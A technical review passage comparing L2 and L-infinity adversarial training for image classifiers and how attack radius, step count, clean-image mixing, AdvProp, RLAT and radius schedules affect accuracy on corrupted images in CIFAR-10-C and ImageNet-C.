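$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^2+\dots+\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

FGSM makes this kind of change, except where a value reaches the end of the pixel range or has a gradient of zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the factor is 55.4. An L-infinity radius of 1/255 corresponds to an L2 length of 0.22, and 8/255 corresponds to 1.74.

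At the radii commonly used in security research, an L-infinity attack moves the image 3.5 times as far in L2 distance as an L2 attack, even though its radius of 8/255 (about 0.03) is a much smaller number than the L2 radius of 0.5. The next table sorts results from the radius sweeps of Kireev and colleagues by L2 distance.

| Training | L2 length of a full change | Equivalent L-infinity radius | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
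|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.46/255 | 83.4% |
| L2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.92/255 | 82.9% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 0.22 | 1/255 | 82.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.3/255 | 79.4% |
| L2, 1 | 1.00 | 4.6/255 | 73.7% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 73.8% |

At lengths of 0.20 and 0.22, the two norms give almost the same accuracy. L-infinity training at 8/255 is as accurate as L2 training at a length of 1, although its changes can reach a length of 1.74. L2 accuracy fell steeply between 0.5 and 1, so an L2 radius of 1.74 would probably give lower accuracy than L-infinity training at 8/255. Much of the apparent harm from L-infinity training therefore seems to come from the larger ball. The comparison at the large radii is rough because the number of attack steps also differed.

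L2 training should do more harm at equal length, because an L2 ball of radius ε√n contains the whole L-infinity cube and touches it only at the corners. The L2 attacker can therefore make every change that the L-infinity attacker can, and more. In the four-pixel example, the L2 attack raised the loss by 0.36 and the L-infinity attack by 0.30. If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, the L-infinity attack raises the loss about 80% as much as the L2 attack does, whatever the size of the image.

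The balls can also be matched by volume instead of length. The L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity ball of radius 1/255 has a radius of 0.105, about half the 0.22 that matching by length gives. This is very close to the best L2 radius of 0.1, though the agreement may be a coincidence, since the searches tried only a few radii. Matching by length gives a good starting point for a search but can't replace it. Applied to the best L-infinity radius, it would give an L2 radius about twice the best one and lower accuracy by about half a point.

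### The norms compared at their best radii

Tuning the radius separately for each norm makes the comparison fairer. Kireev and colleagues did this for the ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10, a wide residual network. They also combined adversarial training with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly transformed copies of an image. AugMix has an optional consistency term that penalises the network when its predictions for the copies disagree.

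| Network and test | L-infinity | L2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 15 main corruptions | 82.7% | 83.4% | 0.7 points |
| ResNet-18, four extra corruptions | 86.6% | 86.9% | 0.3 |
| WRN-28-10, 15 main corruptions | 84.8% | 85.5% | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix, 15 main corruptions | 87.8% | 88.3% | 0.5 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix and consistency term, 15 main corruptions | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.0 |

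L2 matches or beats L-infinity in every comparison, but never by much. A difference of 0.7 points may be more than chance, but the only measure of variation between random seeds, a standard deviation of 0.2 points, comes from RLAT, a related method described below. If results with both norms vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, and 0.7 is 2.5 times that. The wide residual network showed the same difference in separate training runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

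The search favoured L2, however. Near the best values, the grid was finer for L2 than for L-infinity, where each radius was double the one before, so the best L-infinity radius may lie between two of those tried. L2 accuracy varies by at most 0.3 points around the best radius. If the L-infinity curve is equally flat near its peak, the coarser grid lowered the best measured L-infinity accuracy by no more than about 0.3 points. L2 also had three settings near its peak, and the best result from three equally good but noisy runs overstates the true accuracy by almost 0.2 points on average. Together these two effects could account for most of the difference on the ResNet-18.

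L2 is probably slightly better than L-infinity on CIFAR-10-C, but the evidence is weak, and the advantage disappears with the strongest augmentation. Halving the best L2 radius lowers accuracy about twice as much as switching to L-infinity does. Training the ResNet-18 took 1.3 hours with either norm.

L2 training is more accurate than L-infinity training by 0.3 points on clean images, 0.3 at severity 1, 1.0 at severity 3, 1.3 at severity 4 and 0.6 at severity 5. Higher clean accuracy could explain a little under half of the average difference. The rest seems to come from L2 training losing less accuracy as the corruptions become more severe, mainly in the middle of the range.

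### Evidence from other comparisons

When Croce and colleagues introduced the RobustBench leaderboard, they also tested its CIFAR-10 models on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Adversarially trained models, particularly those trained against L2 perturbations, tended to be considerably more accurate on these images than an ordinary model.

This result can't isolate the effect of the norm, because the L2 models were built for a radius of 0.5 and the L-infinity models for 8/255. Based on Kireev and colleagues' sweeps, one would expect an L2 advantage from those radii alone. The leaderboard models also differ in architecture, training method and use of extra data. At the time, the most robust L2 model had a clean accuracy of 95.7%, higher than the ordinary model's 94.8%, whereas every highly robust L-infinity model had lost clean accuracy.

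The same models differed in calibration on clean images. Most of the L-infinity models were underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for the ordinary model. Some of the L2 models were better calibrated than the ordinary one, but only before temperature rescaling. Radius may again be the cause, since training at a large radius lowers a network's confidence.

Kang, Sun and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with each network trained against one type of attack, and tested every network against 32 attacks. These included L2, L-infinity and L1 attacks, an attack on the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to store an image, and an elastic attack that bends the image locally. Each attack was optimised to make the network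 assign the image to a particular wrong class.

Kang and colleagues compared training at L-infinity radii of 1 to 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, with training at L2 radii 300 times as large (300 to 4,800). Their images have 150,528 pixel values, so changing every value by the L-infinity radius gives a perturbation with an L2 length 388 times that radius. The L2 radii were therefore somewhat smaller than matching this length would require. At every pair of radii, the networks trained with L2 were slightly less accurate under L-infinity attacks and more accurate under all the others. The smaller L2 radii may account for part of this.

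Kang and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on the conversion. For the stronger half of the attacks, a single network trained at the largest L2 radius did about as well as, or better than, L-infinity networks whose radius was chosen separately for each attack. They conclude that L2 training is "weakly better". But all their tests used worst-case changes, and a network's resistance to an optimised JPEG attack may not match its accuracy on ordinary compressed photographs. They also found that robustness doesn't always transfer, since training against strong elastic attacks lowered accuracy under every other type of attack.

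A recent theoretical comparison favors L-infinity instead. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study linear classifiers on data with a core feature, which always indicates the class, and a spurious feature, which usually matches the class in the training data but not in the test data. For example, the background of a photograph may indicate a water bird without being part of the bird. To match the budgets by length, they set the L2 radius to √n times the L-infinity radius, where n is the number of feature dimensions. They fit a classifier, attack the training data with it, fit a second classifier to the attacked data, and compare the two classifiers on test data without the spurious correlation.

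L-infinity attacks improved test accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to learn. L2 attacks did not consistently improve accuracy. Both kinds of attack could lower accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn. Experiments on artificial data showed the same pattern, including with standard adversarial training, which recomputes the attacks at every step.

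The difference may come from how each attack spreads its change across the features. Suppose the core feature has an average strength of 2 and the spurious one a strength of 1, and the first classifier gives them weights of 2 and 0.5. An L-infinity attack with a radius of 0.01 weakens both features by 0.01, which is 0.5% of the core feature and 1% of the spurious one. The matched L2 attack has a length of 0.014 and changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it removes about 0.7% of the core feature but only 0.3% of the spurious one. The second classifier would then tend to rely more on the spurious feature after the L2 attack, and less after the L-infinity attack.

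This doesn't contradict the results on CIFAR-10-C, because blur and noise damage the evidence in an image, whereas a spurious correlation makes some of it misleading. Wang and colleagues used only linear classifiers and artificial data, because it is hard to measure how easily a network can learn each feature in real photographs. Their analysis still shows that L2 isn't better for every kind of change between training and test data, even when the budgets match.

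### Why neither norm measures severity well

Neither the L2 nor the L-infinity norm measures how severe a change looks. In CIFAR-10-C, for example, the most severe elastic transformations are closer to the original images in L2 distance than the mildest ones. L-infinity can be even less informative, because changing a single pixel from black to white gives the largest possible distance but leaves the object recognisable.

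Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of a rose hip. They altered it with noise, motion blur, stronger colours and a change towards another class, each with an L-infinity norm of 240/255. The first three versions still show a rose hip, but the fourth shows something else. Because all four changes have the same norm, any radius large enough to include the three harmless ones also includes the fourth, and training on that one would teach the network a wrong label.

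Their alternative measures how far a change moves an image towards training images of other classes. By this measure, noise, blur and compression are small changes even when their L2 norm is large. Another option is a learned distance such as LPIPS. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracked an ordinary network's errors across severities better than L2 distance did for blur, weather and digital corruptions, but not for noise. Muthukumar and colleagues caution that attackers can fool learned distances too, since these are also neural networks.

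### RLAT and the learned perceptual distance

If L2 suits corruptions slightly better than L-infinity, a perceptual distance might do better still. LPIPS is defined by

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\lVert\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert_2^2$$

where φ_l(x) contains the activations of layer l for the image x, and α_l is the weight of that layer. Adversarial training with this distance is awkward, because no simple formula projects a change back into an LPIPS ball. An earlier method, Fast PAT, approximates the attack in several steps, and training a ResNet-18 with it took Kireev and colleagues 9.4 hours.

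Their own variant, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), avoids the projection by changing the activations directly, whether or not any change to the pixels could produce the new activations. One update works as follows.

1. Run the images through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and to the activations of five later stages.
2. At each of these six places, take one step along the gradient, scaled to a fixed L2 length.
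3. Run the images through again with all six changes added, and update the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

The length at layer l is

$$\varepsilon_l=\frac{1}{l}\cdot\frac{n_l}{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where n_l is the number of activations in the layer and n the number of pixel values. This scaling worked better in practice than the simple alternatives the researchers tried. RLAT is thus FGM with extra perturbations inside the network, and training took 1.8 hours.

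On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for L2 training, and its average over three seeds was 84.0%. On WRN-28-10, RLAT reached 85.9% and L2 training 85.5%. RLAT also lowered the calibration error on corrupted images from 10.5% to 9.9%, although clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.1%. Using a perceptual distance doesn't always improve accuracy. Fast PAT reached only 80.6% (82.4% in another of the paper's tables), both lower than L2 training.

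Nearly all of RLAT's advantage over L2 training comes from noise.

| Training of the ResNet-18 | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| L2, 0.2 | 83.4% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| RLAT | 84.8% | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Doubling the L2 radius also improves accuracy on noise, but it lowers accuracy on the other corruptions by a point, a loss that RLAT avoids. RLAT's gain on noise is surprising because noise is the only group where LPIPS was not the better measure of severity. RLAT may therefore help for reasons largely unrelated to perceptual similarity, such as the general effect of perturbing a network's inner layers. Outside the noise group, its largest gain is 3.2 points, on frosted glass blur. RLAT lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, the two corruptions that L2 training harms most, by almost another point each.

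## The attack, the training schedule and the share of clean images

After choosing a norm and a radius, a researcher still has to decide how many steps the attack takes, what share of training images to keep clean, how long to train, and whether to change the radius during training. Studies have measured directly how the share of clean images affects corruption accuracy. Most of the evidence on the other three settings comes from security research, which measured only clean and adversarial accuracy.

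### Why one attack step is enough at small radii

FGSM relies entirely on the gradient g at the original image. If s is the vector of its signs and H the matrix of second derivatives, the loss after the step is roughly

$$\ell(x+\varepsilon s)\approx \ell(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,s^{\top}Hs$$

The middle term is how much the loss would rise if it were linear, and the last term corrects for curvature. The ratio of the correction to the middle term grows in proportion to ε, so for the same network it is eight times as large at 8/255 as at 1/255. The gradient at the original image is therefore a much poorer guide to the most harmful change at the larger radius.

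Gradient regularisation did worse than adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.1, which suggests that the loss's curvature already matters at that radius. A one-step attack can still work there because the loss is computed at the altered image, which includes the effect of curvature along the attack's path, and because the attack's direction only has to be roughly right.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) supports this. At an L2 radius of 128/255, or about 0.5, its CIFAR-10 networks reached 70.8% accuracy under PGD after one-step training and 71.6% after ten-step training, each measured at its best point. Using one step instead of ten therefore lowered adversarial accuracy by less than a percentage point, at a radius five times the best one for corruptions.

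Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) relied on an earlier finding of the same kind when they chose one-step attacks for small radii. They don't compare one-step and multi-step training at the same radius on corrupted images, so the effect of extra steps on corruption accuracy is unknown. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code for the number of steps, because the published command for L2 training at radius 0.1 selects PGD and leaves the step count at its default.

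One-step adversarial training took less than twice as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training of the ResNet-18 took 0.8 hours on one V100 graphics processor, and adversarial training took 1.3 hours. On ImageNet-100, the times were 3.9 and 5.8 hours. If each attack step adds half an hour on CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD would take nearly six hours.

### Catastrophic overfitting at larger radii

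One-step training can fail abruptly when the radius is large, because the network adapts to the single point that FGSM generates. Teymourian and colleagues found that early in training, the loss is almost linear around each image, and FGSM and PGD find similar changes. Shortly before the failure, the decision boundary begins to bend around the clean image and the attacked one, and the bend sharpens until some points near them are misclassified.

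The collapse often takes less than one pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumps and can exceed clean accuracy. Clean accuracy does not suffer, so a researcher who monitors only clean and FGSM accuracy would miss the collapse. Most one-step methods cannot recover afterwards.

Teymourian and colleagues propose using the cosine similarity between the gradient at the start of the attack step and the gradient at the attacked image as a warning signal. This adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients. In one run, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

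Their method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to set the step length. It tracks a running average of

$$v=\frac{s^{\top}g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1},\qquad\text{and sets}\qquad \alpha^{*}=\min\!\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

Here v is the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the attacked image, divided by the slope at the start. If the loss is linear, v is 1 and the limit α* takes its maximum value. If v is three-quarters, α* is four times the reference step α₀, which is where a quadratic loss would peak if its slope fell by a quarter over α₀. SORA then draws a separate step between 0 and α* for each pixel value, so the network cannot adapt to one size of change.

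Simpler remedies start the attack at a random point or shorten its step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports experiments that computed a change with a short step and then stretched it to the L2 length of a full FGSM change. At a radius of 8/255, steps of up to 0.75 times the radius avoided the failure. At 12/255, steps of 0.25 and 0.5 times the radius avoided it, but 0.75 did not. The failure therefore depends on the direction of the final change as well as its length. A very short step lowers adversarial accuracy, because the change then points mostly in the random starting direction. At 8/255, adversarial accuracy was 43.8% with a step of 0.75 times the radius, almost ten points higher than with 0.25.

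Long training increases the risk of catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained to convergence using FGSM with a random start, a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, a setting recommended for short training runs, and catastrophic overfitting eventually occurred. Reducing the step to 7/255 prevented it.

Kireev and colleagues switched to ten-step PGD at 8/255 to avoid catastrophic overfitting and to allow a direct comparison with earlier work. None of these studies measured how this overfitting affects corruption accuracy.

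### Mixing clean and attacked images

In adversarial training, all the images in a batch can be attacked, or some can be left clean. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images attacked, at several L-infinity radii. Attacking all the images gave about the same corruption accuracy as attacking 75%, and higher accuracy than attacking 50% or 25%. They also state that 50% and 100% work almost equally well for L2 training, but the ablation they cite for this covers only L-infinity.

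A short calculation suggests why clean images add so little. Suppose that a share p of the images is attacked and that the radius is small enough for the linear approximation. The average loss is then

$$(1-p)\,\ell(x)+p\,\big[\ell(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1\big]=\ell(x)+p\,\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1$$

The effect of adversarial training depends approximately on the product pε, where p is the share of images attacked and ε is the radius. Attacking half the images at 2/255 has about the same effect as attacking all of them at 1/255, so tuning the radius already achieves most of what mixing in clean images can. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, and a smaller p needs a larger ε to keep the product the same, which may be why the 25% and 50% mixes did slightly worse. Clean images help much more in Gaussian augmentation, where they counteract σ-overfitting.

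### AdvProp and separate batch normalisation

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, argued that mixing clean and attacked images works badly because of batch normalisation. Many networks use this step, which subtracts the batch average from each internal feature and divides by the standard deviation. Attacked images produce different averages and standard deviations from clean ones, so a network that normalises both with one set of statistics fits neither well.

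Their method, AdvProp, keeps a main set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked images. All other weights are shared. One update has three steps:

1. Attack a batch of clean images while the network uses the auxiliary layers.
2. Run the clean batch through the main layers and the attacked batch through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

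At test time the network uses only the main layers. To measure how far the two sets of layers had diverged, Xie and colleagues tested each on clean ImageNet images. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest of a family of convolutional networks, scored 77.1% with the main layers and 73.7% with the auxiliary ones. The gap was only 1.9 points for the much larger B7, so larger networks seem to represent clean and adversarial images more similarly.

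On ImageNet-C, AdvProp lowered the mean corruption error of all eight networks in the family by 2.1 to 7.0 points. Xie and colleagues also tested plain mixing on the two largest networks, with shared normalisation and five-step PGD at an L-infinity radius of 4/255.

| Network | Ordinary training | Plain mixing | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 70.7 | – | 66.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 60.7 | – | 58.6 |
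| EfficientNet-B6 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |

Plain mixing gave more than half of AdvProp's improvement on both large networks. The separate layers added 2.2 points on B6 and 3.1 on B7.

Separate layers helped much less on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues measured 82.9% corruption accuracy for AdvProp and 82.7% for L-infinity training on attacked images only, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AdvProp's clear advantage was on clean images, where its accuracy of 94.7% was 1.4 points higher.

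The choice of radius may explain part of the disagreement. Kireev and colleagues tuned the radius separately for each method, whereas Xie and colleagues used only 4/255 when they compared plain mixing with AdvProp on corrupted images. A smaller radius keeps attacked images closer to clean ones, which should reduce the mismatch that the separate layers correct. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument to explain why their plain mixing did better than that of earlier studies, some of which used 16/255.

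"Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition" trained every network with AdvProp at radii from 1/255 to 4/255 but compared the radii only on clean accuracy, so its results don't show which radius is best for ImageNet-C. EfficientNet-B0 did best at 1/255, with 77.6% accuracy compared with 77.1% at 4/255. EfficientNet-B7 did slightly better at 4/255, with 85.2% compared with 85.0% at 1/255. The number of attack steps also rose with the radius, from one to five, so these small differences may not be due to the radius alone.

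AdvProp takes more computation than standard adversarial training because it trains on both the clean and the adversarial version of each image. With a one-step attack, it needs three gradient computations per batch instead of two, which matches the estimate by Kireev and colleagues of up to 50% more training time. With a five-step attack it needs seven, compared with one for ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that saving computation by cutting five-step AdvProp to 15 passes through the data severely reduced its performance.

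### Training length and robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that adversarial accuracy on test images often peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while adversarial accuracy on the training images continues to rise. They named this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off as training continues.

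Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which a researcher can detect by attacking the training images with PGD. Robust overfitting appears only on images outside the training set, under the same attack used in training.

The table converts their error rates to accuracy and compares the network at its best point with the network at the end of training.

| Training | Adversarial, best | Adversarial, end | Clean, best point | Clean, end |
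|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On CIFAR-10, longer training lowered adversarial accuracy at 8/255 by 8.2 points but slightly raised clean accuracy. Rice and colleagues did not test corrupted images. Corruption accuracy depends on both clean accuracy and robustness, so we can't tell from these figures whether stopping early would improve it.

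Their remedy was to save the network regularly and keep the version with the best adversarial accuracy. When they chose that version using 1,000 images held out from training, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% adversarial accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they chose it using the test set. Weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation did no better than this early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules still produced robust overfitting and reached lower peaks. A short schedule could avoid the decline, but only if its length was chosen carefully. FGSM training for 50 passes, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, ended at about the same accuracy as the best point of a 200-pass run.

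### Robust overfitting and the radius

Robust overfitting weakens as the training radius shrinks. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity radii of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, in units of 1/255, and attacked each network at its own training radius. Robust overfitting was absent at small radii and strong at large ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) compared radii from 2/255 to 8/255 and found the mildest robust overfitting at 2/255.

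The best L-infinity radius for CIFAR-10-C, 1/255, is at the low end of this range. Neither study tested an L2 radius of 0.1, but the image changes it allows are shorter than those at 1/255, so robust overfitting is unlikely there too.

The two studies explain the effect differently. When Yu and colleagues trained at 8/255, leaving out attacked images with a small loss eliminated robust overfitting, but leaving out those with a large loss did not. They suggest that some attacked images become too easy for the network as it becomes more robust, and that fitting these images further causes the overfitting. At small radii, nearly all attacked images have a small loss without causing any decline, so a small loss can be harmful only when the attack is strong.

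Wei and colleagues point instead to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help rule out classes that lack them, but they also raise the score of any wrong class that shares them. Late in training, when the loss is already low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on shared features, but it then generalises worse to attacked test images. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger radius strengthens this tendency. Their ResNet-18 was most robust after 108 of 200 passes, and it relied less on shared features after that.

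No published learning curve shows whether corruption accuracy peaks early in the same way. Kireev and colleagues tested each network only at the end of its 150 passes. At small radii, training to the end probably did not hurt robustness. At 8/255, they used the same network (a ResNet-18), batch size, weight penalty and starting learning rate as Rice and colleagues, who found strong robust overfitting with these settings. They also trained for 100 passes after first cutting the learning rate, so their 8/255 network had probably passed its peak adversarial accuracy. An earlier version might have scored higher or lower than the final network's 73.8% on CIFAR-10-C.

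### Changing the radius during training

Kireev and colleagues held the radius constant in each run. The main alternative is a warm-up, which starts at a radius of zero and raises it steadily, so that the network learns to classify nearly clean images before it faces the full attack. Evidence on networks trained from scratch is mixed. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies, warm-up helped vision transformers on both clean and attacked images but did little for ResNets. Another linear schedule helped only at radii as large as 24/255.

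Other methods give each training image its own radius. The radius is small for images close to the decision boundary, because the network could not learn to resist a large attack there, and larger for images farther away. Ngnawé and colleagues note that finding a suitable radius for every image takes a lot of computation.

Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on another dataset. Most publicly available pretrained networks have had no adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned six of them with L-infinity attacks on five small datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and general objects.

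In tests with two transformers, adversarial fine-tuning at a constant radius of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a radius of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10. By comparison, training from scratch at 1/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only 1.8 points. The images in the fine-tuning experiments were larger, at 224 × 224 pixels, so the same radius allowed an L2 change seven times as large. The tasks were also harder, as most had 100 or more similar classes.

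Ngnawé and colleagues traced the damage to a delay at the start of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rose from the first pass. In adversarial fine-tuning at radius 4/255, it stayed near zero until about pass 10 of 50 on general objects, about pass 25 on cars and after pass 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy. The researchers suggest that the attack distorts useful features before the network has adapted them to the new task.

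Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, postpones the attack and then phases it in:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon_{\text{goal}}\times\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

Here t counts passes through the data, and the standard setting has T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. If the target radius is 4/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 passes. The radius then rises to 1.6/255 at t = 22 and to 4/255 at t = 37, where it stays. A plain warm-up is the special case T₁ = 0.

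For a Swin transformer on the aircraft data at 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and adversarial accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. At this radius, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, but the constant radius gave higher adversarial accuracy in nine of them. The next table compares schedules for the same transformer on the car data.

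| T₁ | T₂ | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (constant radius) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 (sudden jump) | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Raising the radius gradually matters more than delaying the increase. A plain warm-up over all 50 passes recovered most of the clean accuracy, whereas a sudden jump to the full radius after 12 clean passes destroyed what the network had learned. Reaching the full radius later lowered adversarial accuracy, because the network spent less time training against strong attacks. Choosing the radius at random for each pass also worked much worse than the schedule on the harder datasets, because large radii could come up early.

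Xie and colleagues tried the opposite order on ImageNet, training for 175 passes on images attacked at 4/255 and then fine-tuning on clean images. Compared with ordinary training, this raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.8% for EfficientNet-B7 but lowered it by 0.2 points for the smaller B3. They did not report corruption accuracy for this experiment.

Ngnawé and colleagues did not test corrupted images either. In the worst cases, the schedule must still improve corruption accuracy, because a network that recognises only 7.7% of clean aircraft photographs can't do well on blurred or noisy ones. Where a constant radius lowers clean accuracy by only a few points, a schedule could raise or lower corruption accuracy, depending on how much it reduces robustness.

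## How far the result holds beyond CIFAR-10

Tuned adversarial training helps far less on larger photographs than on CIFAR-10. Kireev and colleagues repeated their search for the best radius on ImageNet-100, which has 224 × 224 pixel images from 100 ImageNet classes. L2 training raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%, a gain of 0.9 points compared with 8.8 on CIFAR-10. On full ImageNet, networks adversarially trained for security do worse on corrupted images than ordinary networks do. On some small medical images, however, adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 has produced gains of more than 20 points.

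### Released security models on ImageNet-C

Rusak and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks that other researchers had released, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152. The *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions* lists their accuracy on each ImageNet-C corruption alongside that of ordinary networks.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | Change | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial | Change |
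|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | −8.8 | 35.7 | 35.2 | −0.5 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 | 19.1 | −7.9 | 34.3 | 34.4 | +0.1 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 | 12.4 | −11.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 | −4.8 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | −17.3 | 45.1 | 22.1 | −23.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | +4.0 | 32.8 | 31.7 | −1.1 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 | 30.4 | −8.3 | 48.4 | 30.9 | −17.5 |
| Zoom blur | 36.2 | 31.4 | −4.8 | 40.5 | 32.0 | −8.5 |
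| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | −8.1 | 38.7 | 42.0 | +3.3 |
| Frost | 38.1 | 25.6 | −12.5 | 43.9 | 40.4 | −3.5 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | −40.0 | 49.1 | 4.6 | −44.5 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | −16.9 | 71.2 | 58.8 | −12.4 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | −31.3 | 42.8 | 9.3 | −33.5 |
| Elastic transformation | 45.2 | 45.4 | +0.2 | 51.1 | 47.2 | −3.9 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | +8.6 | 50.5 | 54.1 | +3.6 |
| JPEG | 53.4 | 56.3 | +2.9 | 60.5 | 58.0 | −2.5 |
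| All fifteen | 39.2 | 29.1 | −10.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 | −10.0 |

Fog and contrast, the two corruptions that adversarial training harms most on CIFAR-10, account for about half of the total loss on each network. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from noise, but here the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 8 to 11 points on noise and the ResNet-152 gained essentially nothing.

A general drop in accuracy could explain most of the loss on corrupted images, with no gain in robustness to offset it. The appendix gives neither the clean accuracy nor the training radii of the two adversarially trained networks, but accuracy on brightened images is a rough substitute for clean accuracy, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowers both by about the same amount. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 75% of the ordinary network's accuracy on brightened images and 74% of its average accuracy over all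 corruptions. For the ResNet-152, the shares are 83% and 78%.

The result is similar for a network whose clean accuracy is known, a wide ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks. Croce and colleagues report its ImageNet-C accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.5% | 38.1% | 50% |
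| Wide ResNet-50, L-infinity adversarial | 68.5% | 34.6% | 51% |

The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is 8.1 points lower than the ResNet-50's, and its corruption accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Both networks keep about half of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, whereas on CIFAR-10, L2 training at the best radius raised this share from 78% to 89%. Adversarial training probably lowers accuracy by more than this comparison shows, because an ordinary network of the same width should do better than the ResNet-50.

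Rusak and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that standard adversarial training generally does not improve robustness to common corruptions. They tested adversarially trained models whose radius nobody had tuned for corruptions. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also has denoising layers that the ordinary one lacks, so the two models differ in more than their training.

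They also see a conflict with Kang and colleagues, who found that adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes increased robustness to elastic and JPEG changes. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because accuracy on these two corruptions fell on the ResNet-152 but rose slightly on the ResNet-50, and because Kang and colleagues tested worst-case versions of both changes, which differ from the fixed corruptions in ImageNet-C.

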